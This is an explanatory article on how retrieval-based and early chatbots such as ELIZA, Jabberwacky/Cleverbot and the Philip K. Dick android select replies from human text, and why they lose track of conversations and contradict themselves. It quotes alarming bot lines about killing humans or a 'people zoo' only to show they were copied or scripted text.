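# How chatbots built from human text generate replies, and why they lose track of the conversation

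## What a conversation requires of its participants

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with a person in typed text or speech. Programmers have built chatbots since the 1960s, at first by writing every rule for a reply by hand. Most later chatbots instead use a corpus, a stored body of human text from which the program copies replies or learns to compose them. The replies are often fluent because people wrote them or the text the program learned from. A typical failure is that each reply roughly fits the line before it, but the conversation as a whole stops making sense.

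Suppose a person asks a chatbot its age and it answers, "I'm 17." A few lines later, when the conversation has moved on to work, it says, "I retired last year, at 66." The person objects that both cannot be true, and the chatbot replies, "I know where you live."

A person could say any of these lines, or even all of them as a joke or a lie. But a person who had said 17 would ordinarily remember it and see that 66 contradicts it. That person would also know that an objection calls for an explanation, and that the other speaker will hold a threat against whoever made it. The human speaker has both a record shared with the other speaker and a record of himself.

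### Common ground and how speakers add to it

The shared record is common ground, which is whatever the speakers take each other to know and to have accepted. It grows as they talk. An assertion adds its content unless somebody rejects it, a question adds the fact that the asker wants an answer, and a promise adds a commitment. Corrections add to it too. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, point out that when speakers drop something they had both assumed, they both know they have dropped it, and this knowledge becomes part of the common ground. So a person who had said 17 by mistake could still change it to 66, but the other would know about the change and might well ask about it.

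Clark and Schaefer thought that a remark becomes common ground only once speaker and listener both believe that the listener has understood it well enough for their current purposes. Most earlier theories of conversation assumed that the speaker only had to utter the right sentence at the right time. In Clark and Schaefer's example, Ann tells Bob "She's leaving," meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may be distracted and miss it. He may hear "She's sleeping," or think of Diane, or conclude that Connie is leaving her husband. In each case Ann and Bob end up with different ideas of what they share, and whatever they say next relies on those ideas. People try to prevent this by checking, acknowledging and correcting, which is called conversational grounding.

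Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that speakers look for positive signs that they have been understood, rather than assuming success until the listener complains. People who looked only for signs of trouble, they say, would often accept information with little justification. Clark and Schaefer list five positive signs, running roughly from weak to strong. The listener can keep paying attention, start on a relevant next turn, acknowledge with a nod or an "uh huh", demonstrate what he has understood (with a paraphrase, say), or repeat the words verbatim. Since an "uh huh" must itself be heard and understood, each acknowledgment could seem to require another, without end. Clark and Schaefer answer that speakers expect each piece of evidence to be weaker than the one it responds to, so the chain soon ends with somebody simply carrying on.

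### One question, followed to its end

Clark and Schaefer took their examples from the London-Lund collection, a large set of casual British conversations that researchers had secretly recorded in and around universities. In one, speaker A asks speaker B what they shall do about "this boy". Clark and Schaefer call this step the presentation, in which A puts forward an utterance for B to consider. B has heard the words but cannot tell which boy A means, so B asks "Duveen?", which starts a short detour from the main business. A answers "m", which confirms the name and completes the repair, the steps by which speakers notice and fix a problem of understanding.

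B now answers the original question, proposing to write that he is sorry but cannot teach at the institute. This answer also serves as acceptance. By answering, B passes up the chance to ask for further repair and shows both that he recognised a question and which question he took it to be. A could still object that B had misunderstood, but does not, and only then can both of them look back and treat the question as properly asked.

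B's detour was short because B knew what was missing. A misunderstanding that nobody has noticed is harder to fix. In another recording, a speaker asks who "evaluates" a property and is told that the surveyor for the building society does. He replies "no, I meant" who decides the price at which it goes on the market. The repair depended on the asker remembering what he had meant and comparing the answer with it. In work on computer dialogue, Hirst, McRoy and colleagues (1994), in *Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings*, distinguished misunderstandings from non-understandings, in which the listener knows that he has not understood. For non-understandings, they built two models of how speakers work out together what a description refers to.

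To accept what someone has said, the next speaker has to say something relevant to it. In one conversation from the London-Lund corpus, a speaker interrupts a story to ask a boy's name, but the storyteller carries on about other pupils and the question goes unanswered. Clark and Schaefer count the question as a failed contribution. In the invented exchange, a relevant reply to the person's objection would be a correction or an excuse, not a threat.

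People check understanding more carefully when more is at stake. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan imagines two men arranging to meet at a restaurant. If one of them will be at the bar anyway, he needs less evidence that the other has understood the time. By contrast, callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator in over 70 percent of the cases that Clark and Brennan cite. Checking also depends on the medium. Typed conversation removes nods and tone of voice, and a typed "okay" takes more effort than a spoken one and can interrupt the other typist. But typed lines stay on the screen for a while, so a person who doubts his memory can reread them.

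Clark and Schaefer claimed that their model accounts for most of the successful talk in these recordings, which are of casual British conversation. The transcripts leave out gaze and gesture, so the two could not test the weakest form of evidence, continued attention. Traum, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thought the model's main ideas were important for designers of dialogue systems but its details were hard to implement directly. One difficulty is that the speakers in the Duveen example can tell only afterwards when the question was complete. Researchers who later measured grounding in language models counted simpler things, such as clarifying questions.

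### Two other meanings of "grounding"

Writers on AI also use "grounding" for two other things, and arguments about whether chatbots are "grounded" often switch between these meanings. In philosophy and robotics, grounding usually means the link between words and things in the world, such as a link between the word "kettle" inside a system and actual kettles. Engineers who build chatbots for companies call an answer grounded if it is based on documents the system has retrieved, such as a product manual, so that a reader can check it.

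These properties can occur separately. A robot with a camera may pick out the right kettle every time and never check whether it has understood the request. A help-desk chatbot may quote the manual accurately in answer to a question the customer did not ask. Two people on the telephone can establish common ground about a kettle that does not exist. The invented exchange fails in the conversational sense, and neither a camera nor a manual would be enough to repair it. Unless qualified, "grounding" below has the conversational meaning.

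### What a self-model does

Common ground covers what both speakers have accepted. The two incompatible ages suggest that each speaker also needs a self-model, a lasting representation of who they are and what they have said, which constrains what they say next. A self-model preserves commitments, so that a promise made in the morning still binds in the afternoon. It also rules out contradictions, or at least flags them. Finally, it fixes who "I" refers to, so that the "I" who is 17 and the "I" who retired last year must be the same individual.

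This definition describes function and assumes nothing about consciousness. A hotel's reservation system does a modest version of all three jobs. It stores each booking, prevents two guests from booking the same room on the same night, and sends confirmations in which "we" means that hotel. A self-model does not have to be complete, either. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, observed that people's beliefs can be loosely organised and full of contradictions where their emotions are involved.

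A self-model bears more directly on the ages than on the threat, since people who remember what they have said still threaten one another. But a self-model ties a threat to a particular speaker. Like a promise, a threat announces what the speaker is going to do, and the listener can ask whether that speaker has a motive and the means. A line produced without a self-model may frighten the reader just as much, but it is much weaker evidence of intent.

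### ELIZA, a conversation with almost no record

Historians usually count ELIZA as the first chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote it in the 1960s, and it shows how little of this a program needs to keep a conversation going. ELIZA had no corpus and worked from a script of keywords and hand-written rules, which Weizenbaum (1966) described in *ELIZA*. Its most famous script made it respond roughly like a psychotherapist who turns the patient's statements back into questions.

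The program scanned each typed line from left to right for keywords, replacing "you" with "I" and "my" with "your". If it found several keywords, it gave priority to the one ranked highest in the script, and it never worked on more than a single phrase or sentence of the input. It then tried the templates attached to that keyword until one fitted. In Weizenbaum's example, "You are very helpful" becomes "I are very helpful" after the swap. The first template for the keyword requires "I remind you of" and fails. Another requires "I are" followed by anything, and fits, so the program adds "very helpful" to the stock phrase "What makes you think I am" and prints the result. A counter for that template then advances so that the next match uses a different stock phrase.

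Apart from these counters, ELIZA kept very little. When "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a line, the program stored a reworded copy of the line. If a later line contained no keyword, the program either printed and deleted the oldest stored copy or printed a remark such as "Please go on." Weizenbaum stated in *ELIZA* that the program threw away all other input. The best-known sample dialogue ends with a stored line. The user types only "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that the user's boyfriend "made you come here", a detail from near the start. Weizenbaum wrote a year later that all the other replies in the dialogue respond only to the line just before them, and that any further continuity a reader perceives is an illusion.

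Clark and Schaefer's scale helps explain why ELIZA seems to understand. When the user says that their boyfriend made them come here, ELIZA prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". Between people, repeating the other's words is the strongest evidence of understanding on the scale, because a person has to have heard the words to repeat them. ELIZA repeats them by swapping pronouns. Such signs are good evidence only if producing them normally takes some understanding, which has to be established separately for a machine.

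The psychiatric setting helped preserve the illusion that ELIZA understood its users. When a psychiatrist answers a story about a boat trip with "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes he has a purpose, not that he knows nothing about boats. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write the program and knew what it was, yet after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum had meant to expose how readily people credit a machine with understanding. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) describes it as deeply ironic that ELIZA's fame spread the confusion he had set out to study.

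ELIZA kept almost nothing of either record. It never asked a question like "Duveen?", because Weizenbaum, by his own account, designed it to conceal its lack of understanding, and users can't correct misunderstandings that a program hides. Its "I" also didn't refer to anyone. If a user typed "You are 17" and later "You are 66", the rule described above would put either age after "I am" without detecting the conflict. Weizenbaum wanted a version that could build a model of its user and detect, for instance, when a man who had described himself as unmarried later spoke of his wife. To catch the conflict between the two ages, a program would need to do the same with its own statements.

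A program with hand-written rules could do this to a limited extent. Weizenbaum's 1967 version of the program had a memory and, in one script, asked for missing information. A user gave it some formulas and the radius of a ball, then asked for the ball's area. The program asked whether to treat the ball as a circle, and the user typed "no". It asked whether to treat the ball as a sphere, and the user typed "yes". It calculated the area and then gave the diameter without asking again. The exchange included clarification and repair, and the program kept the result, but this worked only for the few expressions that the script covered.

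Most programmers never saw Weizenbaum's own code and knew ELIZA through copies in other programming languages. A printout of the original code turned up among his papers in 2021, and Lane, Hay and colleagues got it running again in December 2024 on an emulation of the original computer (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). The printout lacks some features described in the 1966 article, including the stack that held lower-ranking keywords in reserve.

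Later designers replaced the hand-written script with human text, which they have used in three ways. Retrieval-based chatbots, the best known of which is Cleverbot, reply with a line chosen from their corpus. The generative chatbots of the 2010s built each reply word by word, using probabilities that a fairly small neural network had learned from recorded dialogue. A large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, takes the conversation so far as a transcript and continues it.

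## Replies copied from stored conversations, 1988–2015

Rollo Carpenter, a British programmer, had the idea for Cleverbot in 1982 and began serious work on it in 1988. He put an early version online in the 1990s under the name Jabberwacky. Weizenbaum had written a script for ELIZA, but Carpenter's program starts empty. It stores what people type and later shows those lines to other people as replies, which makes it a retrieval-based chatbot.

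### How Cleverbot learned from "hello"

Existor, the company behind Cleverbot, explains the program in *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016) by starting with an empty database. A user types "hello", and the program stores it as a way to open a conversation. It has no other line, so it replies "hello". The user types "how are you?", which the program stores as something to say after "hello". It then compares the conversation so far with its records and chooses "how are you?" from the two lines it has. Each new line from a user gives the program more to choose from.

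Each record pairs something the program printed with what a person typed in response. When a later user types something close to the first half, the program prints the second half, so the roles are reversed. For example, if the program prints "are you a robot?" and the person denies it, that denial becomes the program's answer when somebody else asks it the same question. De Angeli and Carpenter, in *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, call Jabberwacky "essentially a mirror of its audience". They explain that it often claimed to be human because most of the people who had talked to it had made the same claim. It also accused its users of being robots.

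Existor estimated in January 2016 that the program had taken part in seven or eight billion interactions since going online, where an interaction is one line from the program and the user's response. The company had kept about 1.4 billion of them and used 279 million to choose replies. (A table in the same account gives 320 million for December 2015; the lower figure seems to date from October.) It used so few partly because of speed and storage, and partly because it filtered the lines, favouring longer and less repetitive ones and largely banning swearing and explicit sexual references. Much of the filtering compared lines with hand-compiled lists, which were more complete in English than in most other languages. Filters like these check wording, so "No, i'm 14" passes easily, because its words are harmless and it is false only in certain conversations.

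Cleverbot chooses a reply by searching its database for the conversation that overlaps most with the whole current one. Existor writes that a "string similarity algorithm" compares whole lines, millions of times for each reply. Such algorithms compare sequences of characters. A common one counts the letters that must be added, removed or changed to turn one line into another, so "robot" and "robots" are almost the same. Existor does not say which measure Cleverbot uses.

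Existor denies that Cleverbot uses simple keyword searches, and adds that it hardly works with words at all. Popular descriptions often contradict this. In some, the program searches for keywords or an exact phrase, and Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human* describes it as keeping track of words and phrases from earlier in the conversation. Existor is in a better position to know, but it never published the algorithm, so nobody outside the company can check. Sources also disagree about dates. Existor says Jabberwacky went online in 1996 and became Cleverbot in 2006. Even a paper Carpenter co-wrote with De Angeli gives 1997 as the year Jabberwacky went online, and other accounts put the launch of Cleverbot in 2008.

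### Comparing lines by the words they share

Researchers who have published their own retrieval methods usually start from words. They first turn each line into a vector, a list of numbers with one position for every word in the corpus. In the simplest version, the vector for "are you married" has a 1 in the positions for "are", "you" and "married" and a 0 everywhere else. The program then scores the similarity of two lines by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

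cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. If neither line repeats a word, this is the number of words the two lines share. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the vectors, so that a long line doesn't score higher just because it contains many words. The score runs from 0, for lines with no word in common, to 1, for lines made of the same words. Word order has no effect, so "you are married" scores 1 against "are you married".

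Two lines that share a rare word like "Ohio" are more likely to be on the same subject than two that share a common word like "you". Most systems therefore weight words by TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. The weight of a word in a line is the number of times it occurs there, multiplied by a number that is larger for rarer words. A common choice is log(N/n), where N is the number of stored lines and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every stored line has a weight of zero, because log 1 is zero, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

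The program calculates the cosine between the new message and every stored input, picks the highest, and prints the reply attached to it.

### A corpus of five pairs

Suppose the corpus has only five exchanges, and a different person typed each reply. A user types "will robots take over the world". With unweighted vectors, the stored inputs score as follows.

| Stored input | Stored reply | Score |
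|---|---|---|
| are you a robot | no i am a girl from ohio | 0 |
| how old are you | 34, married, two kids | 0 |
| are you married | no, i'm 14 | 0 |
| will you be my friend | always | 0.18 |
| will you take over the world | yes and i will kill all humans lol | 0.83 |

The new message has six words. It shares five of them with the last stored input, which also has six, so the score is 5/√(6 × 6), or 0.83. The question about friendship has five words and shares only "will", so it scores 1/√(6 × 5), or 0.18. The question about being a robot scores 0 because the method treats "robot" and "robots" as different words. The program prints "yes and i will kill all humans lol".

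TF-IDF widens the gap between the scores. "You" occurs in all five stored inputs and gets a weight of zero. "Will" occurs in two and gets 0.92 (using natural logarithms), while "take", "over", "the" and "world" occur in one each and get 1.61. If the program ignores "robots", which occurs in none of the stored inputs, the last pair scores 1.00 and the pair about friendship falls to 0.09.

The word "kill" had no influence on the choice of reply, because the program compared the new message only with stored inputs and printed the reply stored with the best match. If the fifth person had typed "no, they can't even fold laundry", the program would have printed that instead, with the same score. The person who typed the line was evidently joking, as "lol" suggests, but the database stores only the words and doesn't record the intention behind them.

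The contradictions arise in the same way. Suppose that before the question about robots, the user had typed the first three stored inputs in order. The program would have said it was a girl from Ohio, then a 34-year-old married parent of two, then an unmarried 14-year-old. Each reply is a sensible answer to its question. A better measure of similarity would return the same three replies, because each question already matches a stored input exactly, with a score of 1. The replies contradict each other because they came from three different people, and the program gives them all as its own.

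### Comparing the message with the replies

A program can also compare the new message with the stored replies and ignore the old inputs. In the small corpus, "are you married" then retrieves "34, married, two kids" because both contain "married". This removes the earlier contradiction, but only by luck. "How old are you" shares no word with any reply, so the program has no basis for choosing one. "Will you be my friend" shares no word with "always" but shares "will" with the line about killing all humans, so the program now returns that line.

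Real systems have combined both comparisons. Ji, Lu and Li (2014), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Short Text Conversation*, used 38,016 posts from the Chinese microblog service Weibo and the 618,104 comments people had left on them. To find a suitable comment for a new message, their system compared the message with both the old posts and the comments, using TF-IDF and cosine similarity.

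Ji and colleagues found that matching against old posts often fails when the stored comment responds to something in the old post that the new message lacks. Comments can also depend on facts outside the post. In one of their examples, somebody posts about watching the sunset from a balcony in Hawaii with a glass of wine, and a commenter who knows the person is there for a conference asks when the talk will be. If a program copied this comment under a similar post by somebody on holiday, the reply would refer to a talk that does not exist.

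Matching against comments has a different weakness, because a good reply need not repeat the words of the message. It still helps when the comment and the message share a rare name, such as "National Palace Museum in Taipei". Either kind of word matching can also miss good replies. When the test message described a boat rowing into the sunset near Sicily, two suitable comments about European sunsets ranked only 22nd and 25th among the candidates because they shared no words with the message.

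To get round this, Ji and colleagues had the system learn from its stored pairs which words in a message tend to go with which words in a reply. It learned two tables of numbers, one for messages and one for replies, which convert both into shorter vectors that the program can compare directly:

score(q, r) = qᵀ L_q L_rᵀ r

q and r are the word vectors of the message and the reply, and L_q and L_r are the tables. During training, the program adjusted the tables so that messages scored highly with the replies people had given them. After training, "Italy" in a post matched "Sicily" and "Mediterranean sea" in a comment. The full system added this score to several others, with weights learned from 12,402 hand-labelled pairs. The reply it ranked first was suitable about 64 percent of the time.

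A dual encoder follows the same plan with neural networks in place of the tables. One network turns the message into a vector x and another, which may share the first one's settings, turns the candidate reply into a vector y. *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (2017) gives a simple way to score the pair, xᵀAy, where the matrix A weights each pairing of a message feature with a reply feature. Programmers train the model on real and false pairs until the real ones score higher.

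This requires a large collection of conversations. *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus* (2015), by Lowe and colleagues, introduced one with almost one million two-person chats in which people sought technical help with the Ubuntu operating system. *A Bi-Encoder LSTM Model For Learning Unstructured Dialogs* (2021) describes how researchers test a model on this collection. The model receives the conversation so far and must pick the real next line from ten candidates. The other nine are chosen at random from elsewhere in the collection, so a model that guessed would be right one time in ten.

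Such a model can use the whole conversation and can learn that two lines belong together even if they share no words. But the test mostly checks whether a line fits the subject and the point in the conversation. A random line from another chat will often concern a different technical problem, so the model can reject it by topic alone. The model doesn't have to detect contradictions, because the wrong answers don't include plausible lines that contradict what the speaker said before.

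Ji and colleagues checked each comment for logical consistency, but only with the message it answered. In their example of an inconsistent comment, the message says that a phone sells well in mainland China, and the reply is a question about when it will go on sale there. By this standard, "no, i'm 14" is a consistent answer to "are you married", whatever the program printed earlier. They deliberately limited their work to a single message and a single reply, as a first step towards full conversation.

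### Why matching more of the conversation is not enough

Cleverbot looks further back than the last line. In an interview quoted by Live Science, Carpenter said that tens of thousands of people may have answered "how are you?", and that the program uses the whole conversation to choose the most suitable of their answers.

Suppose that the small corpus also contained a longer conversation, in which a woman gave her age as 34 and then, when asked whether she was married, typed "yes, nine years". If a program that compared the last two exchanges had just given its age as 34 and was asked the same question, it would choose her answer over "no, i'm 14". The program would sound consistent because both answers came from one person, and people are usually consistent about their age and marriage. Existor similarly describes Cleverbot as borrowing intelligence rather than possessing it.

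A stored conversation stops supplying suitable replies once the current one diverges from it. If the program has been copying a woman's replies and the user asks what her children want for Christmas, a question nobody asked her, it has to take the answer from someone else. Judging by Existor's figures, this probably happens quickly. A set of 50 million lines that the company prepared for neural network experiments contained about 24 million distinct lines, of which only 6 million occurred more than once. The other 18 million or so, over a third of the set, had no exact duplicate. Exact matches for two lines in a row must be rarer still. Even if people had only ten sensible things to type at each turn, nine turns would allow a billion different sequences, more than three times the number of interactions that Cleverbot was using. Conversations in its active data averaged 33 interactions.

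Approximate matching lets a program use stored conversations that don't exactly match the current one, but it can overlook important details. For example, two long conversations may be identical except that the user is called Anna in one and Paul in the other. A measure of overall similarity will rate them as nearly the same. This is probably why Cleverbot, as Existor admits, "forgets names and preferences" and can suddenly change the subject. The name is still in the transcript, but the program has no separate record of whose name it is.

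The transcript also includes the program's own earlier statements. If the program has claimed to be 34, that line affects which stored conversations look similar and so makes some replies more likely. But Existor describes no step at which the program rejects a candidate reply for contradicting the claim, so the transcript falls short of a self-model. The program also has no way to ask a question like "Duveen?" unless a copied line happens to be a question that fits.

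In the Jabberwacky logs that De Angeli and Carpenter examined, users called the program a liar 22 times, usually after it had given them different information at different points in the conversation. When one user demanded its name, it answered, "I already told you it. I'm not repeating myself." The program was probably repeating the irritated reply of an earlier user whom it had asked for a name twice, though the answer reads as if it remembered being asked before. De Angeli and Carpenter regard the word "liar" as anthropomorphism, because it attributes an intention to the machine. Lying about oneself also requires knowing the truth, and the program had no single set of facts about itself.

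The same problem occurs when the lines come from fiction. Charras, Dubuisson Duplessis and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing System-response Retrieval Models for Open-domain and Casual Conversational Agent*, built two retrieval programs on nearly 24 million lines of television subtitles. One used TF-IDF, and the other used vectors that a small neural network had learned for whole lines. The researchers gave both programs 400 lines that people had typed to other chatbots, and human annotators rated about half of the replies as invalid. One reply to "do you like travelling?" was "Alfie, this is Tom."

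The better replies also carried over characters from the conversations they were copied from. One program replied to "i am happy at the moment" with "i'm not happy at Addison", which the annotators accepted as valid although nobody had mentioned Addison. Charras and colleagues tried to fix this by replacing names in the copied lines with names from the user's message. A program could then answer "I love Los Angeles" by saying that Los Angeles is a nice place. It could also answer "Hello Bob!" with "Hi Bob!", which, as they note, is right only if both speakers are called Bob. The annotators often disagreed about which replies were valid. Their agreement was 0.37, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so "about half" is a rough figure.

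### The Guwahati test

Cleverbot's best-known success came on 3 September 2011 at Techniche, a festival in Guwahati, India. The organisers ran a version of the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a human. The South African news site IOL reported in *A computer that's as clever as a human* that 30 volunteers each typed with an unknown partner for four minutes, half with Cleverbot and half with a human. An audience watched the conversations on large screens and voted on them. From 1,334 votes, Cleverbot scored 59.3 percent and the humans 63.3 percent.

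Reports differ about what the percentages measure. IOL writes that 59.3 percent of voters thought Cleverbot was human, while Live Science writes that it fooled 59 percent of the people it talked to. Live Science's version cannot be right, because most of the votes must have come from people who were only watching. Guinness World Records' *Highest score in a live Turing test* explains that voters rated how human each conversation seemed on a scale from 0 to 10, with anything above 5 counting as a pass. If so, 59.3 percent is an average rating of about 6, which could mean that every voter gave about a 6, or that a majority were certain Cleverbot was human and the rest were certain it was not.

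The human score of 63.3 percent is also surprisingly low, which suggests that the conversations probably gave voters little evidence to judge by. IOL's report mentions only one human partner, who may have been an odd conversationalist. The 1,334 votes covered a few dozen conversations at most, so a handful of lucky or unlucky ones could account for a gap of four points.

Four minutes leaves little time for contradictions to appear. Sessions on Existor's websites averaged around 12 minutes and about 30 interactions, so four minutes at that pace allows about ten. Longer contests had gone less well. In 2006 Joan, a Jabberwacky character, won the Loebner Prize, an annual competition modelled on Turing's test in which each judge conversed for 25 minutes. *How to Be Human* (MIT Technology Review, 2006) quoted one judge, who found Joan more coherent than its rivals but "very obviously a program".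 The article also reported that none of the programs could keep a conversation flowing for very long.

The Guwahati test also used a stronger version of Cleverbot than the one available to the public. Live Science reports that the contest version searched its database 42 times before each reply, while the online version searched three times. The audience also judged each hidden partner separately. Shah, Warwick and colleagues (2014), in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, compared this format with one in which the judge questions a human and a machine at the same time and must say which is which. In their 2012 experiment at Bletchley Park, the side-by-side comparison was the stronger test.

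The Guwahati result shows that lines copied from people can seem human to an audience for a few minutes, but it gives no evidence that Cleverbot kept track of what it and the volunteers had agreed on.

### What people typed to Jabberwacky

A retrieval-based chatbot depends on how people behave when they talk to it, and people treated Jabberwacky differently from how they would treat one another. In *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, De Angeli and Brahnam (2008) analysed the words in its logs and found that 10 percent of the word stems (words without their endings) reflected abusive language, and that about 11 percent of the sample dealt with hard-core sex. Users were often rude and kept returning to which speaker was human and which was the machine.

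De Angeli and Carpenter report the same proportions from an earlier analysis. They took 146 conversations from 22 November 2004 and reduced the users' vocabulary to 147 common nouns, verbs and adjectives. The first figure, 10 percent, seems to refer to this list. It does not mean that one conversation in ten, or even one word in ten, was abusive. The most common swear word occurred 70 times, slightly more often than "computer". The sample included every conversation with more than 20 lines from the user but only some of the shorter ones, so people who stayed to talk, or to insult the program, are over-represented.

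De Angeli and Brahnam contrasted their findings with the "Media Equation", the theory that people respond socially to computers as they do to other people. They suspected that earlier studies had supported the theory partly because they left out unpleasant behaviour, and concluded that users treat a talking computer as something between an object and a human being. De Angeli and Carpenter thought that volunteers in laboratories behaved better because they knew researchers were watching.

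Jabberwacky also drew on this behaviour for its replies. In one exchange from August 2005, a user proposes dinner, and the program replies that the user is a computer and can't walk. The user asks for its address. The program refuses, saying the user would kill it, and the user agrees and soon types "I WILL KILL YOU!" The program first begs the user not to, then answers "Good." when the user repeats the threat. Somebody might well have typed either reply in another conversation.

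Since the program learned from its users, the user's threats could have become replies to somebody else. De Angeli and Carpenter write that filters had removed most of the abusive language from Jabberwacky's database, though it still sometimes answered taunts with taunts of its own and was occasionally provocative unprompted. But threats don't always contain swear words, and Existor's later description of Cleverbot's filters mentions swearing and sexual references but not threats. De Angeli and Carpenter suggested reversing Jabberwacky's filter so that both sides could be aggressive, and studying the resulting conversations.

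## Alarming lines from early chatbots, 2005–2016

People who received a threat from Jabberwacky usually saw it alone, at the end of their own conversation with it. Television, YouTube and Twitter later brought a few chatbot lines to far larger audiences, who often saw little of the preceding conversation. A robot on American television offered its interviewer a place in a "people zoo", two copies of Cleverbot argued in a classroom demonstration, and Microsoft's Tay posted racist messages on Twitter. How much each line reveals about the machine depends on where the words came from and how the program chose them.

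### The Philip K. Dick android

Philip K. Dick, who died in 1982, wrote the story behind the film *Blade Runner*. In 2005 the roboticist David Hanson built a talking robot with Dick's face, and Andrew Olney wrote its conversational software. In a 2011 television clip, an interviewer asked a version of the robot whether robots would take over the world. According to *Sci-fi author's robotic clone plans to keep humans in a 'people zoo'* (Love, 2015), the robot called the interviewer a friend and promised to be nice even if it evolved "into Terminator". It added, "I'll keep you warm and safe in my people-zoo".

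*Upending the Uncanny Valley*, by Hanson, Olney and colleagues, describes the 2005 machine. Speech recognition software turned a visitor's question into text, a program chose a reply, and a synthetic voice spoke it while motors moved the face. The corpus included 14 of Dick's most important works, four volumes of letters, four biographies containing interviews, and 15 other interviews, speeches and short stories.

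The program found replies in several ways. It had prepared answers to some simple questions, so the robot might say "Green" when a visitor asked its favourite colour. It could also fall back on a simple ELIZA-style chatbot, which might respond to a question about the President by asking which President the visitor meant. For other questions, the program searched the corpus using latent semantic analysis, which can find passages on a related subject even if they share no words with the question.

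Latent semantic analysis starts with a table of word counts, A, which has a row for each word and a column for each passage. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition then splits the table into three:

A = U S Vᵀ

Each column of U is a pattern of words that tend to occur in the same passages. S gives the strength of each pattern, and V shows how closely each passage matches it. The program keeps only the strongest patterns, typically a few hundred in a large corpus. It can then describe a passage and a new question by how much of each remaining pattern they contain, and compare them using the cosine measure explained earlier.

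Suppose three passages, with their most common words removed, read "robot circuits", "android circuits" and "river trout". The strongest pattern (strength 1.73) combines "robot", "android" and "circuits". The next (1.41) combines "river" and "trout", and the weakest (1) contrasts "robot" with "android". If the program keeps only the first two patterns, it treats "robot" and "android" as interchangeable. A question whose only listed word is "robot" then gets the following scores.

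| Passage | Score from shared words | Score from two patterns |
|---|---|---|
| robot circuits | 0.71 | 1 |
| android circuits | 0 | 1 |
| river trout | 0 | 0 |

The second passage now matches the question because "robot" and "android" both occur with "circuits". But the method ignores word order, so it treats "the robot guards the man" and "the man guards the robot" as identical. It could find a passage about robots and captivity without distinguishing the captive from the jailer.

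If a question produced only a short vector, usually because few of its words carried much weight in the corpus, the android's program used the ELIZA-like chatbot. Otherwise it retrieved 20 of Dick's past interview answers by cosine similarity, estimated how likely each candidate reply was to be acceptable, and returned the one with the highest estimate. If the reply seemed to stop before the end of a speaker's turn, the program extended it. Hanson and colleagues also had to decide how much text to copy at once. A whole paragraph by Dick would usually make sense on its own but might not suit the question. Short phrases would be easier to fit to the question but harder to join together.

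The 2005 machine had a database about Dick's life and stored new faces so that it could recognise them later, so a promise to remember its friends would have had some basis. But the "I" in a retrieved interview answer referred to Dick, and Hanson and colleagues describe no part of the system that could plan what to do with people after the conversation.

The robot in the clip was probably a different machine. According to Hanson Robotics' *Philip K Dick*, the original disappeared on a flight in late 2005, and the company built a new version in 2011 with the Dutch broadcaster VPRO. The company describes the new robot's computer vision and the 36 motors in its face, but not its conversational software. The clip probably comes from an episode of the PBS programme NOVA scienceNOW, which KPBS's *NOVA scienceNOW* (2011) lists for 23 February 2011. The episode is no longer available to stream, and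 PBS's *What's The Next Big Thing?* gives only a summary, which mentions social robots that "carry on conversations, even make jokes".

No published record shows which layer produced the zoo reply. Dick can hardly have written the sentence about evolving into Terminator, because he died two years before *The Terminator* came out, although Love thought the reply sounded like something from one of his novels. The reply also stays on one subject for several sentences, as if somebody had composed it whole, and Emerj's *Screw Electric Sheep! Androids Dream of People Zoos* describes it as sounding scripted. Most likely somebody on the project wrote it in advance, since a question about robots taking over the world was easy to predict. But Emerj also mentions interviews with other writers and a connection to the internet, so the program could have taken the words from either source.

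### Two copies of Cleverbot

A recording made at Cornell University in 2011 shows the origin of the lines more clearly. Hod Lipson, who taught a class on artificial intelligence, asked two doctoral students, Igor Labutov and Jason Yosinski, to prepare a demonstration. They first tried connecting ELIZA to itself, but it soon began repeating itself (*Short interview with creators of Cleverbot avatar video*, Boing Boing, 2011). They then connected two copies of Cleverbot so that each received the other's output, and started the conversation with "Hi" (Steele, *Chatty robots go viral on YouTube*, 2011). They fed the text of the conversation to a speech synthesiser and added two animated faces, one male and one female.

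Techdirt's *Pure Awesomeness* (2011) transcribes the opening of the conversation. The male avatar says it is "Great" and the female says it is "okay". When the female asks whether the male is good, it replies, "Yes, I am good. I just said I was." The female denies this and claims to have said it instead. Two people could settle the dispute by recalling that the male had said "Great" a few lines earlier, but the male avatar changes the subject with "So you are a robot."

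The word "So" makes this sound like a conclusion, but it doesn't follow from the dispute about who is well. The female avatar says no, its name is Cleverbot. The male insists that it is a robot called Cleverbot, and the female agrees: "I am a robot." One of them then says that they are robots together, in the part Gizmodo quotes, and the next line is "I'm not a robot, I'm a unicorn." Steele attributes the unicorn line to the male avatar and supposes that a human must once have typed it.

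Each reply makes some sense after the line before it. "I just said I was" probably came from an irritated user, like Jabberwacky's complaint about having to repeat its name. A flat denial is a common response to such a claim. The turn to robots is also unsurprising, since users had spent years arguing with the program about which of them was the machine. But no subject or claim about identity lasts more than a few lines.

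Both avatars took their lines from the same program and database, and the students supplied the faces and voices that made them seem like two people. Existor later said it had rules to stop Cleverbot from learning from conversations with itself or other bots.

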